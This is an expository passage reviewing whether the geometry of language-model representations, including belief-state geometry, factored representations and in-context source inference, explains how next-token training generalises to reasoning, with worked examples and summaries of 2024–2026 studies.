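# Whether the mathematical structure of large language models explains why next-token training generalises to reasoning

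## Next-token training and the argument from geometry

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers set the parameters mainly by running the model over trillions of words and adjusting them after each batch of predictions, so that the true continuation becomes slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to logic, arithmetic or proof. Yet the resulting models solve problems whose solutions appear nowhere in their training text, and researchers disagree about why. One widespread explanation is geometric: training arranges concepts in a space of thousands of dimensions, so that distances and directions carry meaning, and reasoning is computation on that arrangement.

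### From text to vectors

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In next-token training, also called pretraining, at each position in a passage the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the passage, so nobody has to label the text.

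Developers measure the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and a toy model with a three-token vocabulary gives "Paris" a probability of 0.727, "Rome" 0.268 and "banana" 0.005. If the next token is "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.727, or about 0.32. The loss would be 1.32 for "Rome" and about 5.3 for "banana", because the model gave them lower probabilities. On real text, no model can bring the average down to zero, because most passages could reasonably continue in more than one way.

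Geometry enters with the rule that produces these probabilities, and it enters by construction. The network turns the context x into a vector (a list of numbers), λ(x), and holds a learned output vector γ(y) for each token y. The dot product λ(x)·γ(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, gives the token's score. The softmax rule then makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the score:

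p(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

In the toy model, let λ(x) be (2, 1), and let the output vectors be (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (−1, 0) for "banana". The scores are 3, 2 and −2, and their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.14. Dividing each exponential by their total, 27.6, gives the probabilities above.

By the rule, the logarithm of the odds between two tokens equals λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)). The difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" is therefore a direction, and the context vector's position along it fixes the odds between the two words. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Each step pushes λ(x) toward the vector of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors. In the example that average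 is (0.990, 0.727), so the push points along (0.010, 0.273), almost entirely in the coordinate that separates "Paris" from "Rome". Contexts that tend to precede the same tokens receive similar pushes. These results are mathematical, but they cover only the last step of the computation and the odds of the next token, so they do not yet give a geometry of facts, let alone of valid arguments.

Most of the computation happens earlier in the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends on the token alone. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, the attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward step computes on each position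 separately. After the last layer and a rescaling, the vector at the final position is λ(x). Researchers call any of these internal vectors a representation. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96 layers and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers at each position.

The model generates text by picking a token according to its probabilities, appending it to the text and running again. If it writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought), those steps become part of the context for every later token.

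A base model is one that has had only next-token training. Before releasing it as an assistant, developers usually train it further on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs, for instance when the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Next-token training scores the model's prediction of each token against an existing text, while reinforcement learning can score a whole answer regardless of how the model reached it. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen problem-solving methods that nobody has written down.

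### How much there is to explain

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which govern how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, whose training text could not have contained a published proof because none existed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than humans have ever written. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), released a day after the proof, confirms that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that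 several independent checking programs accept the proof.

There have been other cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Whether such systems "reason" is still disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. A machine-checked proof is valid, though, so the dispute can only be about the process that produced it.

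These results are poor evidence about next-token training alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document released with the model, describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful change in the training summary for the newest models. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) gives a fuller recipe for MiniMax-M3. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write proofs, check them and repair them after criticism, with a verifier built to let few false proofs through. When used, the model generates a population of candidate proofs and picks one by tournament. It scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, above the threshold for a human gold medal. The base model, reinforcement learning and search all contributed to that score, but the total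 does not show how much each contributed.

People also use "generalises to reasoning" to mean different achievements, which causes much of the disagreement about it. Addition is a convenient example.

- New instances are fresh problems of a familiar kind. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that has read some of those sums and gets the others right generalises in this sense.
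- Recombination covers problems that are longer than those in the training text, or that join familiar steps in an unfamiliar way: adding twelve-digit numbers after reading mostly short sums, or adding inside a puzzle about calendars. A model can handle new instances perfectly and fail here, for example if it has acquired a separate procedure for each length of number.
- Far transfer means success in a domain unlike anything in the training text, such as a formal system that somebody invents after the training text ends, with its own symbols and rules. It is the hardest of these to test, because the training text covers so much that few domains are clearly outside it.

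Recall can be mistaken for any of them. Test questions often leak into training text. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory, that researchers must therefore separate algorithmic reasoning from recall of the test items.

The Riemann proof is clearly more than recall or a new instance of a familiar exercise. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would be large-scale recombination, while a new type of mathematics looks more like far transfer. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell whether it offers either. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so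 that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, an explanation must account for exceptional recombination alongside weak far transfer, and one that predicts general reasoning in every domain would be wrong.

### The argument in five links

The geometry argument can be set out as a chain of five claims:

1. Predicting text well requires tracking what produced it.
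2. Gradient training stores that information as directions and distances.
3. High dimension leaves room for very many concepts.
4. The layers compute inferences on this arrangement.
5. The same computations work on problems unlike those in training.

For a training text that contains many sums, such as "4817 + 2965 = 7782", link 1 is that a model cannot predict the digits reliably without doing something equivalent to adding. Link 2 is that training places the numbers so that their sizes or digits correspond to positions and directions. Link 3 is that the model has room to do this for numbers alongside cities, grammar and everything else. Link 4 is that the layers take the positions of two numbers and produce the position of their sum. Link 5 is that the same operation extends to longer numbers, or to prices and dates. None of these links follows from the one before, although each sounds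 natural after it.

The first link has the most intuitive appeal. An online explainer, *Why does predicting the next token end up doing reasoning?*, puts the case with arithmetic, computer code and stories. A model that has memorised text but has no grasp of arithmetic cannot reliably continue arithmetic it has not met, so only representations that capture what produced the text will drive the loss down across the whole corpus. The explainer traces this framing to talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and it concedes that the idea is an intuition and not a proof. The weak point is the word "requires". The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digits alone usually narrow the leading digit of the sum to two candidates. A model that had picked up those two regularities and never learned to carry would already predict much better than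 chance. Perfect prediction of sums demands addition, whereas good prediction may demand only a bundle of partial rules. (Theorists make the perfect case exact with belief states, the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states of the process producing the text.)

The softmax rule supplies a reason for link 2, at least at the output. *I Predict Therefore I Am* goes further, using a model of text in which hidden, discrete concepts generate the tokens. It proves that, under what its authors call mild conditions, next-token training yields representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. The theorem applies to text generated this way and doesn't establish how closely human writing fits the model. A network can also have information without holding it in a convenient form. For example, it could encode the size of a number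 in a complicated pattern across thousands of coordinates, with no single direction along which size increases.

Link 3 mainly answers the objection that a model may seem to have too few dimensions for everything it has to represent. A space of 12,288 dimensions has only 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing concepts along these is called superposition. This explains little about reasoning, because a network with random parameters has just as many dimensions but cannot add.

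Link 4 moves the argument from what the model stores to what it uses, which requires different evidence. A probe, a simple function that researchers fit to read some quantity off the representations, can show that the size of a number is present, but not that the model relies on it when producing the sum. To show that, researchers need to intervene by changing the representation and checking whether the answer changes as it should. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes earlier work on the geometry of reasoning as mainly diagnostic, and treats this as a shortcoming. One of the studies it cites measures how far a model's internal path strays from a "reasoning manifold" to diagnose failures, and another describes the path from sentence to sentence as a random drift that switches between regimes. These descriptions may well be accurate, but they identify a geometric signature after the fact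 and do not show that the geometry does the reasoning.

The conclusion depends on link 5, because the other four links are not enough to establish it. For example, a mechanism could add four-digit numbers by an elegant geometric operation but have no way to represent a fifth digit. Links 1 to 4 would all hold for this mechanism, but it would still fail at recombination.

### How the popular version joins them

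Popular accounts tend to present the five claims as one. An example is the blog post *High-Dimensional Manifolds and the Rationality of Next Token Prediction*, in which Wu argues against dismissing language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string probable words together without understanding. Wu starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that data with very many coordinates often lie on or near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions (a manifold). Wu claims that human knowledge forms such a surface and that predicting the next token means finding a geodesic on it, a shortest path like a great-circle route on a globe. On this account, logical inference is the shortest path from premises to conclusion, and a model that joins ideas from distant fields is taking a shortcut that specialists cannot see.

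Wu is right that a simple training objective does not imply a simple mechanism, so "it only predicts the next word" does not explain how the model makes its predictions. Wu's argument from geometry is much weaker. Wu cites research finding that token embeddings lie on lower-dimensional manifolds, which is relevant to link 2. Wu then makes claims about geodesics, which would be a version of link 4, and about transfer between domains, which is link 5, without separate evidence for either.

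The geodesic claim also lacks the mathematics it needs. A shortest path requires a measure of length and two endpoints. Wu specifies no measure, and a model partway through a proof does not yet have the conclusion to use as an endpoint. Next-token training minimises average surprise, which is not a length. There is no reason to expect short paths to be valid either. On any ordinary measure of similarity between texts, "7 × 8 = 54" is about as close to "7 × 8 =" as "7 × 8 = 56" is.

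The picture also fits almost any outcome. Wu allows that some regions of the manifold are sparse and that "truly novel discoveries" may be disconnected from the rest. Claude's success on the Riemann hypothesis can therefore be explained by a path to the proof, but a failure could have been explained just as easily by placing the proof in a disconnected region. Wu also attributes the sudden appearance of abilities in larger models to a threshold of data density, below which a model only matches patterns, but gives no value for the threshold and no way to measure it. The popular version therefore cannot be the evidence for the five links, although these problems do not refute them.

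### What an explanation would have to do

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls present understanding "primitive" and sets out seven requirements for a mature theory. Such a theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it stops applying). These requirements are for a theory of the whole field, but three matter most for the narrower question of why next-token training leads to reasoning.

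An explanation of why next-token training generalises to reasoning should derive that generalisation from the training process. Training is unusually open to study because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every parameter and internal vector as training proceeds. The derivation is hard because these components interact in complex ways. An account that starts from a finished model and finds an attractive shape inside it skips the derivation, so it doesn't show whether training had to produce that shape or merely happened to.

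A mathematical explanation of reasoning should also predict where reasoning will appear and where it will fail. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* tests predictions of this kind for geometry, on a small scale. The paper uses artificial data sources for which it can calculate in advance the arrangement that an ideal predictor needs. One source is a classical process with hidden states. A second can be described by quantum mathematics but not by any finite set of classical states, and a third has no finite-dimensional quantum description either. The paper then trains transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on the data and tests which geometry they learned. The calculated geometry could have been wrong, so any agreement with it is some evidence for the explanation. A comparable prediction about reasoning would be that a given model will fail on a specified class of problems,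 such as sums above a certain length.

The remaining demand is to distinguish a model that reasons from one that merely fits its data, and the loss is little help with this. Suppose that the digits which depend on a long chain of carries make up one token in a million of the training text. A model that fails on all of them, with an average loss of 5 on them, has an overall loss only 0.000005 higher than an otherwise identical model that predicts them perfectly. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even though only one of them can add. To tell them apart, researchers have to set problems on which the rule and the shortcut give different answers, or intervene on the representations to find out which one the model is using.

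## What accurate prediction requires a model to track

Link 1 of the geometry argument is the claim that predicting text well requires tracking what produced it. Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and one of its theorems establishes something close to this claim for perfect prediction. Trained networks never predict perfectly, so experiments are needed to test whether the claim is true of them. Most of the experiments so far use small networks and artificial text.

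### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

The theory treats text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a generator with a set of states that the reader cannot see. At each step the generator emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token x, a table T(x) lists in row i and column j the probability that a generator in state i emits x and moves to state j. With enough states, possibly infinitely many, a hidden Markov model can reproduce any distribution over sequences of tokens, including that of English text, even though English does not look much like the output of such a generator.

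A predictor that knows these tables must still work out which state the generator is in. Its belief state, η, is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

The final 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT(x), and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This sum is also the probability the predictor had given to x.

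*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. In state S0 the process emits 0 and moves to S1, in S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR, and in SR it emits either bit with equal probability and returns to S0. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle believes each of the three states has probability 1/3.

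Suppose the first token is 0. A generator in S0 was certain to emit it and move to S1, which puts 1/3 on S1. A generator in SR had an even chance of emitting it and moving to S0, which puts 1/6 on S0. S1 cannot emit 0. The numerator is therefore (1/6, 1/3, 0), and dividing by its sum, 1/2, gives (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next token is 1, the generator must have been in S1, because S0 emits only 0. It has now moved to SR, so the belief becomes (0, 0, 1), and the reader knows the exact state from then on.

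The same arithmetic gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) after the sequence 10. The three cases below give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it.

| Text so far | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

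A predictor that kept only its next-token forecast would treat these cases alike and make worse predictions one step later. If the next token turns out to be 1, the chance that another 1 follows is 1/3 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1/2 in the third. To minimise its average surprise over a whole text, an ideal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures, even if those futures only differ many tokens later.

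Accurate prediction requires tracking only the information in the earlier text that bears on what comes next. This is a little weaker than tracking what produced the text. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences, so a reader could not identify which one produced the text, however much of it they had. For the sums in the earlier example, tracking the predictive information is probably enough, because the remaining digits depend on the two numbers and not on who is adding them.

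### Belief geometry in trained networks

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The process above can reach only seven such points: the centre, the beliefs after 0, after 1 and after 10, and the three corners. Researchers call the arrangement of reachable beliefs the belief geometry of the process. They can calculate it from the tables alone, before training a model.

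For their main test, Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. No sequence of tokens reveals the hidden state with certainty, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences with the ordinary next-token loss, then applied linear regression to the 64-dimensional residual stream after the last layer to find the plane that best matched the calculated beliefs. The network's vectors formed the same fractal when projected onto that plane.

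A regression on 64 numbers could overfit, so the researchers ran two controls. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with a similar error. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which context belonged to which point, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, and the match improved as the loss fell.

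In Mess3, contexts with similar beliefs also have similar next-token probabilities, so a network that stored only its next-token forecast would look much like one that stored beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and 1 is perfect). The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The network had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token, though these appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers.

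The predictions have also held for sources that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) used two such sources. The first is the four-token Bloch Walk, which a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, could generate. The second is the Moon process, which no finite quantum generator can produce, though a three-dimensional vector is enough to predict it. The mathematics describes how a few continuous numbers can summarise the past, and nothing quantum happens inside the networks.

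The researchers compared the angles between pairs of calculated states with the angles between the corresponding states decoded from the networks. For transformers and for LSTMs, an older recurrent design, the R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. A conventional approximation that uses only the last three tokens reached at most 0.56 on the two exotic processes, and networks with random parameters fitted badly. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* reports that a single linear map (plus a constant) recovers the predicted geometry in all four architectures it tested. The geometry therefore seems to come from the data and the training objective rather than from anything specific to transformers. The Bloch Walk also supports the weaker reading of link 1, because it shows that a network can hold what the past implies about the future even when there is no finite list of hidden causes to assign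 probabilities to.

All of this evidence comes from probes. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 experiments found the results of Bayesian updates in the network but did not test whether the network carries out those updates.

### Why a transformer keeps more than the next token needs

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a vector of fixed size, so that vector must hold any information about earlier tokens that later predictions require. A transformer doesn't have this constraint because its attention step can look up any earlier token, and the full text so far contains all the information the past provides about the future.

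*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) defines a belief state more broadly, as any vector from which one could sample the entire rest of the text with the correct probabilities. It then proves that a network can predict every next token perfectly even when the vector entering its output step is not a belief state. This can happen when the last layer drops distinctions that the next token does not need, as it did in the bit-comparison process. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress their history into a compact state, and that they often learn shortcuts that generalise poorly as a result. A model can also reach a low loss without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked parameters that does this while solving the bit-comparison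 process perfectly.

So the loss alone cannot explain why trained transformers have belief geometry, and part of the explanation must lie in how training works. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies two mechanisms. In pre-caching, the error on a later token changes the computation at earlier positions, because attention connects them, so the network learns to compute information before it is needed. In circuit sharing, the transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others, where it may not help predict the next token.

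The paper tests this by switching the mechanisms off in two-layer models. In a task that requires tracking the most common token so far, that token was hardest to read from the model's representations when both mechanisms were off, and restoring either one made it easier. The model could not learn a harder version of the task without pre-caching. The paper also examines OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its representations include both squares that matter for the next move and squares that do not, but the squares that matter are easier to read. This unevenness departs from the theorem, because an ideal predictor would need every square that could affect a later move.

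### Separate parts in separate directions

Text has many properties that vary at once, such as its topic, its tense, who is speaking and which brackets are still open. Suppose there are fifty such variables with three possible states each. A belief over every combination needs 3⁵⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 7 × 10²³, which is far more than any residual stream has dimensions. If the variables are independent once the text is known, fifty separate beliefs carry the same information. Each needs two numbers, since its three probabilities sum to one, so the total is 100.

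In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn a joint or a factored representation. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, and merged the five outputs at each step into a single token. The network saw the 432 possible combinations as unrelated symbols, with nothing in the training text to indicate that each had five parts. A joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

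The networks learned a factored representation, with each process in its own plane and the planes close to perpendicular. At the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The processes were already separated in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too small for a joint representation, which might have caused the factoring. But the researchers found a similar tendency to factor at 480 dimensions, where a joint representation would have fitted. Factoring also appeared when the processes formed a chain, with each depending on the outputs of the ones before it.

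These results leave open whether networks factor because the data allow it or because training favours it. To test this, the researchers replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes the five beliefs no longer independent. A token that is very unlikely under the first process is probably noise, so a good predictor should also discount what it suggests about the other four. A model that keeps five separate beliefs loses this information and predicts less accurately. Yet at every noise level the networks' representations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps, and only later expanded. With 20% noise they stayed close to the factored form throughout training.

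Shai and colleagues interpret the early bias toward factoring as built into the architecture. Recurrent networks showed it too, though less cleanly at larger sizes. The softmax rule may cause some of it. When the parts are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of five separate terms, and the output step also works by adding separate contributions. This would explain the early bias without assuming that the architecture favours separate parts as such, but it does not account for the details of the noise experiment.

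Factoring is the most plausible route from link 1 to recombination, the ability to join familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A network that keeps the parts separate and updates each by its own rule can represent a new combination once it has learned the parts, whereas a network that stores each combination separately learns nothing about those missing from its training data. A factored model could carry a digit in a calendar puzzle by the same operation it uses in plain addition. But the paper measures geometry and contains no test of reasoning. A direct test would withhold certain combinations from training and then check the model's predictions on them. Even success would only show that the state transfers, since writing a proof also requires applying the right operations in the right order.

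The researchers acknowledge another limitation, which is that in their processes each part's belief corresponds one-to-one with the forecast for that part's next output. The results are therefore evidence about how a network arranges predictive information, but they don't add to the earlier evidence that it stores more than it needs to predict the next token.

### Inferring the source of a text

A training corpus contains recipes, court judgments, computer code and forum arguments, and few passages begin with a label identifying their type. A predictor therefore has to infer which source a passage comes from, as well as the state of that source.

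In the simplest case, coin A lands heads three times in four and coin B one time in four, and somebody picks one at random and flips it repeatedly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by three, and each tail divides them by three. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability of coin A is 0.9. The forecast for another head is the weighted average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The predictor's parameters stay fixed during the four flips, but its forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

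When the sources have hidden states, the full belief consists of a weight for each source multiplied by a belief about that source's hidden state. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, derived the geometry this implies and looked for it in a transformer. Their training text came from two versions of Mess3 with the same three tokens, and each sequence stayed with one version for 127 tokens. The predicted geometry is a pair of cones. Each is a stack of copies of one version's fractal, which grow as the evidence for that version increases and shrink to a point as it fades. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the residual stream on new contexts with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network, so a probe can extract a fair amount even from a network that has learned nothing. The beliefs have five dimensions and the next-token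 forecast only two, so the network again stored more than it needed to predict the next token.

In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to a text without any change to its parameters. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability is a predictable result of training on mixed sources, though it surprised many researchers when it appeared in large models. They predict how the loss should fall along the context and confirm the prediction on artificial data.

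Language models trained on real text can also predict sequences from artificial sources. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, put sequences from artificial hidden Markov models into the models' prompts. The models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum, but it is less clear what method they use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) lists belief tracking as one of several possible methods that fit some of the observed behaviour, and notes that nobody had checked any of them against the models' internal activations.

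*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from intervention for a simpler source. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast for the next one closely matched the true distribution. Its internal representations of different means lay along one curved line, and those of different spreads lay along another. When the source switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the forecast moved quickly to the new mean but widened for about 300 tokens, much as a forecast should when its source becomes uncertain. The researchers then altered the representations directly. Moving them in a straight line from the region for 300 toward the region for 700 shifted the forecast but made it much too wide, whereas moving them along the curve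 shifted the mean and largely preserved the spread. The model's output therefore depends on this geometry, although inferring a mean is much simpler than following an argument.

The training mixture also limits inference about sources. An ideal predictor of that mixture can only reweight the sources in it, and Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues prove that in-context performance on any task depends on the collection of tasks in pretraining. For a formal system unlike anything in the corpus, such a predictor can at best use the sources that fit least badly. Factored beliefs would loosen this limit, since a new system might be an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts, but the predictor still couldn't infer a system whose parts are themselves new.

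### What a low loss guarantees

By the chain rule of probability, a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model with perfect next-token probabilities therefore also has the perfect distribution over whole documents. Real models make small errors at every token, however, and these could accumulate until a long text becomes incoherent. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that under certain conditions the errors do not accumulate in this way.

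Their theorem concerns checkers, which are small programs that read a text up to some point and the next k tokens, then return yes or no. A checker might test whether brackets match or whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns yes on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. The procedure picks a starting size at random from a suitable range, trains a recurrent network of that size to the lowest next-token loss it can reach, and does the same for a slightly larger one. If the larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, the procedure returns the smaller network; otherwise it continues with larger sizes. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough. No checker within a chosen size ℓ and running time then has an advantage above ε. The required network size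 grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and does not depend on document length.

The proof uses any successful checker to build a better model. Suppose a checker has an advantage of α over some model. Multiplying the probability of each block it flags by e^(−α) and rescaling lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, where k is the window length in tokens, and a slightly larger network can carry this out. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by that much, no such checker exists. For ten-token windows and a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 per token. Nobody needs to identify the checkers, because minimising the loss deals with all of them at once.

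This result is attractive for reasoning. In Cao and Vempala's example, a corpus contains multi-step calculations that a small network can check. A model that minimises the loss on this corpus will produce correct derivations of up to k tokens, within the tolerance. The result is a version of link 1 for imperfect predictors, and it is stated without reference to geometry.

The tolerance allows more error than it seems to, though. In the earlier example, one token in a million depends on a long chain of carries. A checker that reads ten tokens at a time can catch a wrong digit in at most about ten windows per million, so its advantage is at most about 0.00001. A model that gets all of these digits wrong would still satisfy the theorem for any larger ε. Ruling out such a model would require an ε below 0.00001, which makes the factor 1/ε⁴ in the size bound exceed 10²⁰.

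Some regularities also require more computation than any feasible predictor can perform. Cao and Vempala consider texts that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a reader can easily check it. But a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number, which is believed to be intractable for large enough numbers. This does not contradict the theorem, because its bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with k.

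The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size, and gradient descent may not. *The Belief State Transformer* examines a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the path. After the first step, each point has only one way onward, so the model can copy the rest of the path from the list. Ordinary transformers learn to do this early and then guess the first step, succeeding at most one time in five when there are five paths. Their loss on that one token could still fall by up to ln 5, or about 1.6. But the paper proves that once a network has learned to copy perfectly, learning the right first step is at least as hard as a problem on which gradient methods are known to fail.

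Transformers trained to predict the preceding token from the text after it, as well as the next token, solved every version of the puzzle in the paper. Teoh and colleagues instead train the network to predict its own next internal vector along with the next token, and prove that if it makes both predictions perfectly, its final vector must be a belief state. They report gains over plain next-token training in reasoning and planning. These results suggest that the standard objective doesn't reliably produce complete belief states by itself.

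### Beliefs in models of real text

The networks with the clearest belief geometry learned from generators with a few hidden states. Nobody can write down the generator for natural language, so there is no ideal belief to compare a model's internal states with. Researchers have tried two ways to address this problem.

One approach is to plant a hidden variable in otherwise ordinary prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had an existing language model write 400,000 short documents while nudging its internal vectors in one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The active direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea knew the writing model's probabilities under each nudge and could therefore calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer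 on the documents alone.

A linear probe recovered the ideal belief from this model with an R² of 0.49, a respectable score for a faint signal in real prose. It identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance. Jerpelea also trained a control model on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. This model could not learn the ring's transitions, yet a probe on it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction by its recent effects. Only the remaining 0.08 can be attributed to learning how the hidden variable moves, which is what distinguishes belief tracking from recognition. On text before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring is useless, the two models were indistinguishable.

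The other way is to search a finished language model for shapes that look like beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson then grouped related features and found thirteen groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as a belief over three or more states would.

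A group of features can fill a triangle without encoding a belief if each feature covers a different part of it. Levinson's main test was therefore whether a position in the triangle predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature does. Of the 13 groups, 3 passed near the corners, 4 passed in the interior, and 5 passed in at least one of the two regions. None of the three comparison groups, which were assembled from random features, passed in either region.

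Only one group also had causal support. Its corners seem to correspond to grammatical person, and pushing the model's vectors toward a corner produced text of the matching kind with a score of 0.419, the highest of any group. The margin is thin, though, because the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. The same group also failed the interior test, which is the more informative of the two because a real belief in the interior would be divided between possibilities, and no single feature could stand in for it. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says a body of natural text with reliable labels for the hidden variable is still missing. Until one exists, the case for link 1 in large language models rests mainly on how they handle invented sources in their prompts.

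## How word statistics become directions and shapes

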